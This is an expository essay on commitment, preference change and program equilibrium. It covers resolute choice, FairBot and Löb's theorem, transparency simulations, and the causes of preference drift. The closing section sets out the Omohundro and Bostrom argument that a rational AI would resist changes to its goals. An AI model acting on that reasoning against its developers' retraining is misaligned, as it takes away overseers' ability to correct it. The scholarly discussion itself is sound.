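Under Gauthier's later test, you may rationally drink the toxin because ending up richer and briefly ill is better than never having formed the intention. You can therefore intend to drink it. This solves the puzzle only if tomorrow you should compare drinking with never having intended to drink, rather than with not drinking.

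### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen studied how agents handle plans they will later be tempted to abandon. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later follows it because of that earlier decision, even though it would have chosen differently without a prior plan.

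If the second agent is naive, it sees that a sincere plan to return the help will get it 3 instead of 1, and it adopts that plan. Once it has been helped, it reconsiders and doesn't return the help, because keeping the benefit gets it 5 instead of 3. A first agent that could read only the second agent's current intention would find it sincere, help it, and end up with 0. To avoid this, the first agent would need to see how the second will choose when the time comes.

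A sophisticated second agent foresees that it would keep the benefit and break its promise, so it can't promise sincerely and gets no help. Both agents then get 1. This foresight protects the first agent, but it doesn't help the second unless the second can find an outside arrangement that will hold it to the promise. That arrangement would be worth up to 2 to the second agent.

If the second agent is resolute, it plans to return the help and does so, and both get 3. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) appeals only to the agent's own interests. It argues that rational people who know each other to be rational "owe it to themselves" to cooperate, because each does better that way.

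In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh asks McClennen, as he asked Gauthier, why an agent that still wants the best outcome for itself should stick to its resolution after receiving the help. McClennen answers that a resolute agent never acts against the preferences it has *for actions* at the time of choice. It prefers to return the help as part of the plan, even though, judging by outcomes alone, it would prefer to keep the benefit without returning the help. McClennen thinks preferences that shift with the context in this way are sometimes useful and therefore rational, though most theorists regard them as a sign of irrationality.

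This brings MacIntosh and McClennen close together, and MacIntosh says readers can take his proposal as an elaboration and defence of McClennen's. The two may still disagree about whether the agent's preferences have to change. MacIntosh's question is still a good one unless a resolute agent has really come to prefer returning the help, in which case it has no temptation to resist.

### Changing what one wants

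MacIntosh's own solution is for the second agent to change its preferences before the first agent looks at it. He argues that ordinary instrumental rationality applies to choosing what to want as well as what to do, so an agent should adopt whichever preferences would best serve its current ones and then act on the new ones.

Suppose the second agent at first cares only about its own payoff. It sees that it will get no help unless it cares about reciprocating. So it comes to care enough that keeping the benefit without reciprocating is worth only 2 to it. This change leaves it better off even by its original preferences, since it ends up with 3 instead of 1. After receiving the help, it reciprocates without any sense of sacrifice.

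The agent also has no reason to change back. If it stopped caring, it would keep the benefit, and that result is worth 2 by its current preferences. Its old preferences would favour changing back, but it no longer has them. A mechanism leaves the old preferences in place, so the agent keeps its agreement while wishing it didn't have to. With revised preferences, MacIntosh says, the agent is "a happy and willing Co-operator". This answers the objection he raised against Gauthier.

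The new preference has to be for returning help as an end in itself. If the second agent valued returning help only as a means of getting help, it would stop valuing it as soon as the help arrived. MacIntosh therefore distinguishes the reason for acquiring a preference, which can be purely practical, from what the preference is for. A first agent that inspects the second needs to check whether it values returning help as an end or only as a means, because either kind of agent would want to return the help at the time of inspection.

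The content of the preference also matters. In a sequential exchange, the second agent can see that it has already received help, so it only needs to prefer returning the help to keeping the benefit without doing so. MacIntosh shows that when both sides choose in secret, ranking mutual cooperation first may not be enough to make cooperating the better choice. He values mutual cooperation at 40, successful cheating at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being cheated at 10. If each player thinks there is an even chance that the other will cooperate, cooperating and defecting both have an expected value of 25.

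He therefore recommends a more complicated ranking. The agent prefers to cooperate with others whose preferences are like its own, and to defect against anyone who will cheat it or who would cooperate with anybody. An agreement can still fail under this ranking, because if the second agent discovers after the harvest that the first would have helped anyone, its new preferences favour keeping the benefit. A generous first agent would be wise to make its help conditional and to make sure that the second agent can see this.

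Kavka doubted that a rational agent could change its preferences simply because doing so would benefit it. He thought the agent would have to arrange the change as if it were operating on a machine, and that the result would be a kind of corruption. MacIntosh agrees that it would be corrupt to believe something because the belief is useful, since beliefs should follow the evidence, but he sees no similar standard for what we want for its own sake. Someone who thinks that certain things are objectively worth wanting will disagree, and much of the dispute depends on whether any things are.

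MacIntosh admits that people may not be able to change their preferences in this way. Anyone who can't would be foolish to count on the money from the toxin offer when signing a contract for a house. But he thinks something similar happens as people grow up. A teenager who wants acceptance learns that he will get it only by becoming independent of other people's approval, and in time he comes to value independence. If the second agent needs a slower and more burdensome method, such as training itself, the change is still worth making as long as the method reduces its payoff by less than 2.

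Another difficulty is that an agent that revises its preferences whenever this serves them may later find a reason to revise them again. Suppose the second agent owes help to twenty neighbours, and a powerful stranger will prevent it from returning the help of nineteen unless it stops caring about the twentieth. The agent might then best serve its concern for returning help by dropping part of that concern. MacIntosh's argument shows that receiving the help gives the agent no motive to change back, but it doesn't rule out every later offer that would make a change worthwhile.

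### Reasoned change and change from outside

Apart from such offers, the revised agent can think about its agreement for as long as it likes and still want to keep it. But it may later stop wanting to, because preferences can also change without the agent having any reason to change them. MacIntosh remarks that "people can be conditioned into almost anything" to show that an agent could acquire an entirely new basic preference. An agent could lose a basic preference in the same way.

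Suppose that after the first agent has helped, something outside the second agent's reasoning, such as retraining by a developer, weakens its concern for returning help. The second agent again prefers keeping the benefit to returning the help, so it keeps the benefit, without making any mistake in its reasoning. On MacIntosh's view, this choice is rational because a rational choice depends on the preferences the agent has when it chooses.

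The new preference was stable because the second agent's old preferences no longer counted once it had given them up. But if an outside cause removes the new preference, that preference no longer counts either. The agent's earlier concern for the first agent then gives it no reason to perform, just as its earlier selfishness gave it no reason to cheat. MacIntosh's solution therefore protects an agreement if the second agent reconsiders after receiving its benefit, but not if an outside cause changes its preferences.

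A mechanism would do better here because it would make the agent return the help even if the agent's preferences changed. This assumes that the outside cause didn't alter the mechanism too. The first agent might reasonably prefer to deal with an agent under a compulsion that MacIntosh would call irrational, rather than with one that is glad to cooperate for now.

While the second agent still cares about returning the help, it has a reason to avoid anything that would make it stop caring. A farmer who means to repay his neighbour tomorrow might refuse to spend the evening with friends who always talk him out of returning favours. He can take this precaution only if he knows how his friends influence him and is free to stay at home.

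## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

In the cap game, Rose gained nothing by seeing whether Bill was about to hand over his cap, because his move didn't depend on hers. Computer programs can make their moves depend on each other's, because a program's code contains its whole disposition and another program can read that code before acting.

### The program game

In a program game, Rose and Bill each submit a program without knowing what the other will submit. A computer runs both programs, giving each the text of the other, and each program's output determines whether its author hands over the cap or keeps it. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and its formal development to Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's point that a program is both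 a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others' code, such that no player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If Rose and Bill both submit this program, the texts match and they get 3 each. If Bill submits any other program, the texts differ and Rose's program keeps her cap. Bill then gets 1 if his program keeps his cap and 0 if it hands the cap over, so he can't gain by switching. Rose is in the same position, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

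The dominance argument fails here because Bill can't assume that Rose's action will stay the same if he changes his program. Gauthier made the same point about visible dispositions.

A promise to cooperate if the other side does can be ambiguous or impossible to keep when the other side's promise is also conditional. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, note that if both players commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem by responding to each other's text, which is fixed before either program acts.

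Cooperation between exact copies is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, to one copy. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect. If a population were evenly split between ten versions of the program, Rose would meet her own version a tenth of the time and average 1.2 per meeting, even though every program was meant to cooperate. She could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

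### Running the other program

Rose's program could instead run Bill's program to see what it does. But if his program does the same, hers runs his, which runs hers, and so on without end.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the loop by adding chance. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies what it does. If that probability is 5%, two such programs running each other stop after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so Rose and Bill swap caps. The paper compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

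These programs respond to behaviour, so adding a comment to the code makes no difference. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two programs that act the same are treated the same. The drawback is that Rose's program occasionally cooperates with one that always defects. With a 5% chance of immediate cooperation, such a program would earn Bill 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, still much less than 3.

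### Looking for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that can't be cheated in this way. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

A proof here is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. The theory can express facts about programs because programs can be coded as numbers. As long as it proves only true statements, FairBot never hands over its author's cap to a program that keeps its own author's cap.

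Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This outcome is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to another endless loop. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

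The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional only states that a proof of P would be reliable, and we might expect a system to be able to prove that about every statement.

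Let A be the statement that Rose's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that Bill's does. The two programs may be written differently. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Rose's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So the system can prove that if B has a proof, A is true. In the same way, it can prove that if A has a proof, B is true.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". It can easily be extended into a proof of A and a proof of B.
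3. By step 1, both A and B are then true.
4. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and Rose and Bill swap caps.

The last step may seem suspicious, so here is how Löb's theorem works in this case, following an outline by Critch and colleagues. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."

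Suppose S has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that S has one. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and the programs cooperate when they find it. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This statement is S itself, so we have proved S. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. Because S refers to itself, the argument doesn't need an endless series of programs reasoning about each other.

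The result depends on which action requires a proof. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The same reasoning applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when FairBot meets this more trusting program. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so in a proof system that treats the two words alike, the programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the cap payoffs, FairBot's author gets 5 and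 the other player gets 0.

Two FairBots are in equilibrium only if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates this condition from whether the two programs cooperate. Bill could get more than 3 only if his program kept his cap while Rose's handed hers over, and FairBot prevents that.

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so Rose gets 3 when she could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. MacIntosh recommended much the same policy when he argued that agents should prefer to defect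 against anyone who would cooperate with everyone.

### Limiting the search

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none.

The limit on proof length can matter even when the other program is simple. A program whose only instruction is to defect will obviously defect, but no formal proof of this fits in ten characters. A billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, should be plenty. Two FairBots with too low a limit would also fail to find the proof they need, and both would defect.

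Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length to show that the programs cooperate when the limit is high enough. Roughly, if the system can prove that any sufficiently short proof of P would make P true, then P has a proof within the limit once *k* is large enough. The theorem establishes that such a *k* exists but does not give its value. This extends the result from ideal agents with unlimited time to programs that always finish.

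The limit also means that the other program must be understandable as well as cooperative. If Bill's code is so tangled that any proof that it cooperates would be too long, Rose's program defects even if his would have cooperated. Leskelä's point that an agent may have another's complete code without understanding it applies here too.

If FairBot searches for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the proof's length, so even a short enough proof could take a very long time to find. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost immediately. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two such programs, but they leave building them and finding out how different they could be as an open problem.

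It is not known whether two PrudentBots with the same search limit cooperate. To cooperate with a copy of itself, PrudentBot must prove that the copy would defect against a program that always defects. The copy would defect because its own search for a proof of cooperation would fail, but proving that a search fails may take more space than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome depends on an open question about the length of such proofs.

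### Which agreement will the programs keep?

Mutual cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Rose can guarantee herself 1 by keeping her cap, and Bill can stop her from getting more by keeping his. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players can produce, provided each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves. The programs carry out the agreed actions if everyone has submitted the agreed program, and punish anyone who hasn't.

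These outcomes can be very unequal. Suppose the agreed program has Bill always hand over his cap while Rose hands hers over half the time. Rose then averages 4 and Bill 1.5. If Bill submits a different program, Rose's program keeps her cap and he gets at most 1, so he does better by accepting the agreement.

Kalai and colleagues proved a more complete result for two-player games, which they call a commitment folk theorem after the similar "folk theorems" for repeated games. Each player chooses a commitment device, which may be a program, a contract or an agent acting on the player's behalf, and each device responds to the other player's choice of device. Players can also play the original game without committing.

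An example from Kalai and colleagues shows why Tennenholtz's result needed extending. Two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. They could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who gives way. But if they randomise separately, each fighting with the same probability, they average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both will fight or both will give way. Kalai and colleagues therefore let the commitment devices use a lottery that both players help to control.

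In another example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate and neither spouse gains by changing lawyer. Hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because if only one spouse switches to a flexible lawyer, both lawyers are still aggressive and neither spouse is better off.

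The folk theorem shows that good agreements are possible, but it doesn't show that players will reach them. In the cap game, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. If Rose submits the program for her 4-to-1.5 agreement while Bill submits the one for an equal swap, the texts don't match, and Rose and Bill get 1 each. FairBot avoids some of these mismatches because it doesn't require identical texts, but the players still have to agree on what counts as cooperation.

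*Commitment Design*, a preliminary paper by Xiong (2018), claims that a suitably designed procedure for making commitments can always achieve an efficient outcome, one where no player can do better without another doing worse. This would reduce the risk of wasteful equilibria, but someone would first have to design the procedure and get the players to use it.

### When the players have secrets

The cap game assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. In many real negotiations they don't, and the ability to make commitments may not be enough for them to cooperate. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) use the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers the second a share, and the second can accept or fight. Only the second knows whether its army is strong or weak.

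Suppose the territory is worth 1, each country loses 0.1 if they fight, whoever wins, and the second country wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The second country therefore expects 0.7 from war if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and it will accept a share of that size. If the first country thinks there is a one-quarter chance that the second is strong, it expects 0.625 from offering 0.2 and only 0.3 from offering 0.7. It makes the lower offer, and if the second country is strong, they fight and waste a total of 0.2.

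In the example, the second country would like to prove its strength, but it keeps inspectors out because they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let players disclose information on condition that the other side has made a suitable commitment. The second country could submit a program that admits the inspectors only if the first country's program will offer an acceptable share and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others punished it.

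Conditional commitments can achieve fewer outcomes without this kind of disclosure. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that their outcomes must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by misrepresenting its private information. A promise to give strong countries a larger share is not incentive compatible, because a weak country would also claim to be strong.

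Letting others read a program can expose private information contained in its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code that makes decisions from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure environment that releases only what the agents have agreed to disclose.

### Seeing part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that can't fully read each other. In their model, each program receives probabilities for which program the other player submitted. The actual program has probability 1 if transparency is full. If there is no transparency, the probabilities are the same whatever the other player submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

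Each program is given a level of caution. A program with a caution level of 0.8, for example, cooperates only if there is at least an 80% probability that it would cooperate with the other program under full transparency. FairBot loses its complete protection because it may now cooperate with a program that it would have refused to cooperate with under full transparency.

In the simulations, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Players choose from eight programs, including FairBot, the more trusting program described earlier, a version of tit for tat, and programs that always cooperate or always defect.

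With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one group the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which they both cooperate 11/18 of the time and average 1.5 each. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, to see which of these equilibria a population might reach. Every population they tried under full transparency ended up fully cooperative, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. This offers some hope that players will reach a cooperative equilibrium, at least when they can gradually adopt more successful programs.

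They then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The scale measures the fraction by which the available information reduces uncertainty about which program the other player submitted. That information came from either how similarly programs behaved or how similar their code was.

Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With information about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at transparency 0.47. At 0.48, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

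The sharp thresholds resemble Gauthier's condition for constraint to be advantageous, but these figures can't be compared directly with his because they are not detection rates. They also depend on the eight programs available and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes involve the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation under full transparency, and there was no single threshold. Universal defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

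### After the reading

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of transparency don't help. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Then, if the players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. This could happen if Rose can test how Bill's program behaves in some situations but not in the one that matters.

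Reading a program's complete code prevents such a substitution before the reading, but not after it. All the results about programs that read each other's full code assume that the program being read is the one that determines its player's action. In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer both reads and runs the submitted programs, so neither player can swap programs between the two steps. He also assumes that the players carry out the actions their programs select, and notes that the computer need not have the authority to make them do so.

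Outside the model, an agent must show that the code it has shared really governs its behaviour, which DiGiovanni and Clifton count as an obstacle. If other agents cannot verify this, cooperation can fail even if the code and every proof about it are correct.

Suppose Rose and Bill have each submitted a FairBot, and each program has read the other and found the proof it needs. Before the programs act, each player can secretly replace their program with one that keeps the cap. Neither program checks the other again. The payoffs now depend on who replaces their program, with Rose's payoff listed first.

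| | Bill leaves his program in place | Bill replaces his program |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose leaves her program in place** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Rose replaces her program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so if both follow their own interests, they replace their programs and get 1 each.

In the sequential exchange, the first agent reads the second's program, proves that it will return help, and helps. If that program is then replaced even once by one that keeps the benefit, the first agent gets 0. Even with a correct proof, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of an unobserved replacement is below two thirds. A second agent that cares only about its own payoff will make the replacement whenever it freely can.

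After a program receives help, it might rewrite itself, or someone might replace it. If the program contains an instruction to rewrite itself once it has been helped, an agent that reads the code beforehand can take that into account. But an owner's plan to install a different program may not appear in the code, and neither may a developer's plan to retrain an agent.

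## Why do an agent's later preferences differ from those it agreed with?

An agent's preferences can change after it makes an agreement for several reasons, including retraining by a developer. Some changes follow from how the agent already weighs the future, so it could calculate them when it agrees. Others come from experiences it hasn't had yet, or from people whose plans it doesn't know. The table lists the main causes. It also includes shifts in opportunities, which can look the same as changes in preference to an observer.

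| Cause | What changes | Could the agent know when it agrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | How it ranks two options as they come closer | Yes, if it knows how it discounts delay |
| New experience | What it values | Sometimes the direction, rarely the details |
| The agreement itself | What it values, through bargaining, receiving or performing | Often, since it knows the terms |
| Self-modification | What it values, by its own decision | It knows its present plans but not every later reason to revise them |
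| Alteration or replacement by others | What it values, or who has to perform | Only if it knows the others' plans |
| Shift in opportunities | Its options and their results | Yes, if it can foresee the shift |

### Preferences that reverse as time passes

People usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Suppose a reward of *V* that is *D* days away is worth *V*/(1 + *D*) to a farmer now. He promises to work for his neighbour on day 10, and in return he will get a share of the harvest worth 10 on day 12. If he breaks the promise, he can spend day 10 at a fair, which will be worth 6 to him that day.

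| Day | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| 5 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 8 | 10/5 = 2 | 6/3 = 2 |
| 10 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 6/1 = 6 |

On day 0 the farmer prefers to keep his promise, so he can make it sincerely. By day 8 he is indifferent, and on day 10 he goes to the fair. This is a preference reversal, a switch in the ranking of two options caused only by the passage of time. He has used the same formula throughout and learned nothing new. He also loses by breaking his promise, since he gives up 10 to get 6, whereas the second agent in the sequential exchange gained by breaking its agreement.

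The harvest always comes two days after the fair, but this delay reduces the harvest's value more as both events get closer. On day 0, the delay makes the agent divide that value by 13 instead of 11, a reduction of about 15%. On day 10, it makes the agent divide by 3 instead of 1, a reduction of two thirds.

Exponential discounting avoids this reversal. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the same fraction *k* for each day of delay, so two extra days always multiply its value by *k*². Keeping the promise is therefore worth 10*k*²/6 times as much as breaking it, whatever the date. If *k* is 0.9, the ratio is 1.35 on both day 0 and day 10. If *k* is below about 0.77, the farmer prefers the fair from the start, so he can't sincerely promise to work.

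Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved a general version of this result. People who discount rewards by their distance from the present and keep reconsidering their plans are sure to stick to them only if they discount at a constant rate. Giving extra weight to a particular date doesn't make them change their plans. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but that reason doesn't get stronger as the day approaches.

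Strotz supposed that most of us are born overvaluing whatever is close in time. He mentioned that the United States Army used to offer volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which attracted people who wanted the security of the army, but not just yet. There is also experimental evidence that preferences reverse as the time to act approaches. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) offered people free film rentals. Most people chose a lowbrow film if they had to watch it immediately, but over 70% of the films they picked four or more days ahead were highbrow.

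The farmer could work out on day 0 that he will change his mind after day 8. Strotz argues that people may abandon their plans even when their expectations about their future desires and means all prove correct. A farmer who foresees this can decline to promise, or look for a way to bind himself.

Strotz also thought that parents and social pressure teach people to plan consistently. This training changes how some people discount, while others keep their original discounting and only learn to act as if their rate were constant, so they occasionally splurge or binge. Two farmers with equally good records could differ in this way, and the neighbour would have more to fear from the one whose discounting hadn't changed. The calculation for day 8 works only for someone who discounts by a known formula and whose tastes otherwise stay the same.

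### New values from experience

In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) give an example of changing tastes. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. She then has a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and finds that she now prefers soup with turmeric to fish. She couldn't have ranked this dish earlier, because nobody can want a particular thing without having any idea of it.

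Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (Cambridge University Press), a survey of the subject, think that what we want sometimes changes fundamentally. They also raise the possibility that our most basic preferences never change and we only learn more about how to satisfy them. On that view, she always wanted tasty food and has only learned which food is tasty.

The dispute matters to anyone inspecting an agent. If the agent's basic wants are fixed, an inspector who found them would only have to predict what the agent will learn. If they can change, the inspector could know everything the agent wants now and every fact it will discover, and still not know what it will want next year.

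Experience can also weaken a value, and people sometimes expect this. Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind and asks for it.

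He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only "his corrupted later self". She promises. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that he can't release her, and that doing what he asks would betray the young man she loved and married.

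The young nobleman foresaw the direction of the change but not the experiences that would cause it. He could have predicted it by looking at older landowners, even if nothing in his own thinking suggested it. Parfit doesn't say how the ideals fade. The man may have read the economists and decided that socialism was a mistake, or he may have grown used to being rich. If his wife gives in, the peasants lose the land either way, but he could offer them his reasons only in the first case.

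### When the agreement changes what the parties want

An agreement can change the preferences that led to it, and the change can start during the bargaining. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, describes walking down a street in a foreign city where hawkers sell cheap ornaments. He thinks the goods aren't worth the €20 the hawkers ask, or even the €5 they might eventually accept. But if he listens to them, there is an even chance that they will talk him into wanting something. The ornaments would then attract him more, though he would have learned nothing new about them.

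Receiving a benefit can also change what an agent wants. Spohn points out that hunger comes and goes several times a day because of food and digestion, and that we get tired of things. An agent that agreed to an exchange because it badly wanted the first agent's help may be less interested in the whole arrangement once it has had that help. This differs from the temptation in the sequential exchange, where the second agent wanted the same things throughout.

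Carrying out an agreement may change an agent's preferences in its favour. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who decides that a healthy life without nagging friends matters more to him than cigarettes. At first he still craves them, but after months without smoking he comes to dislike it. This change involves no discovery or further reasoning. If he had promised his friends he would stop, the promise would have been hardest to keep in the first weeks, when a friend worried about a relapse would have had most reason to check on him.

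Agents are more likely to foresee these effects than the effects of experience in general, because they know what they are agreeing to and can ask others who have made similar agreements. They may still get only rough odds, like Spohn's even chance with the hawkers.

### Changes by the agent and by others

An agent may also change its preferences on purpose, for instance because others will help it only if it cares about returning help. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, gives the general rule that an agent should keep a value if keeping it makes the thing valued more likely, and revise the value if revising it makes that thing more likely. If neither makes a difference, the agent may do either.

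His example of the last case is a man who likes collecting peaches. When peaches become extinct and his collection rots, liking them can no longer help him get any, so he is free to take up philosophy instead. An agreement that relies on an agent's devotion to a cause has a similar weakness. Once the cause becomes hopeless, the agent can give it up without being irrational, even if it never planned to.

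The philosopher David Schmidtz suggests another reason for taking on new aims. Someone who wants only to stay alive may get bored and careless. To give himself a reason to be careful, he comes to want to raise children, and he may later give his life for them. MacIntosh replies that a fully rational person wouldn't need the second aim, since wanting to live would be enough to keep him careful. Agents that do get bored might still find Schmidtz's method useful, but they would have to accept that the new aim could override the old one.

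An agent knows about any change to its preferences that it is already planning, but it may not foresee circumstances that would later give it a reason to make another. When somebody else makes the change, as when a developer retrains an AI system, the agent may not know about it beforehand. Voters can also replace the government that signed a treaty. Nobody's preferences need to change in that case, because different people with different preferences now have to carry out the agreement.

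Parfit describes a stranger kind of replacement, in which two people fuse into one and their conflicting desires cancel out if they are equally strong. If a socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates him, the result is an undecided voter who is indifferent to Wagner. Such effects could be as predictable as those of dominant and recessive genes, but only to someone who knew who the other person would be. A firm that may merge is in a somewhat similar position when it signs a long contract, because its later preferences will depend partly on which firm it merges with.

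### When only the opportunities change

States can break agreements without any change in what they want. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and only the next two years matter. The first state would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but its rival is growing stronger, so that probability will fall to 0.2 next year. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, and the winner would take all the yield from then on.

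If the first state fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and its rival expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better if they agreed that the first state takes the whole yield this year and 0.55 next year. The first state would then get 1.55 and its rival 0.45.

But next year the rival could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it will demand at least 0.7 instead of settling for 0.45. That leaves the first state with no more than 0.3. If the first state waits, it can get at most 1 this year and 0.3 next year, and this total of 1.3 is less than the 1.5 it expects from war. So it attacks, even though both sides know all these numbers and can see that war will waste 0.2.

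Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used reasoning of this kind to explain why fully informed states might fight. The size and speed of the shift matter. In the example, the first state would do better to wait if its chance of winning next year were going to stay above 0.4. Powell (2006) extended the reasoning to disputes over things that states can't divide, which he argued are also commitment problems. Two states could avoid a war by drawing lots for such a prize, but the loser might then fight for it anyway.

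The rising state wants as much of the yield as it can get, both when it makes the promise and when it breaks it. Complete access to its leaders' minds would only confirm the danger. The first state could make the same forecast by counting soldiers and factories, and it might prevent the war by slowing the shift in power. Neither step would help if the danger were a change in what the rising state's leaders care about.

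### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a sufficiently rational AI system would resist changes to its preferences. An agent can expect its future self to pursue whatever goals it has then. If those differ from its present goals, its future self will probably do less for the present ones, so by its present standards it should try to prevent the change.

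MacIntosh reaches a similar conclusion about rational agents in general. As long as an agent's values affect the world only through its own actions, the agent serves those values best by keeping them. If it would lose a value without reinforcing it, it should do so. He adds that a fully rational agent would keep the value automatically, without reinforcement.

A partner therefore has a reason to keep its current goals, whether it cares about returning help or is selfish. Omohundro and Bostrom also allow for exceptions. For example, an agent may gain by changing its goals when others can see them. So the argument is least reliable when agents are transparent to each other, which is when the first agent most wants to rely on it.

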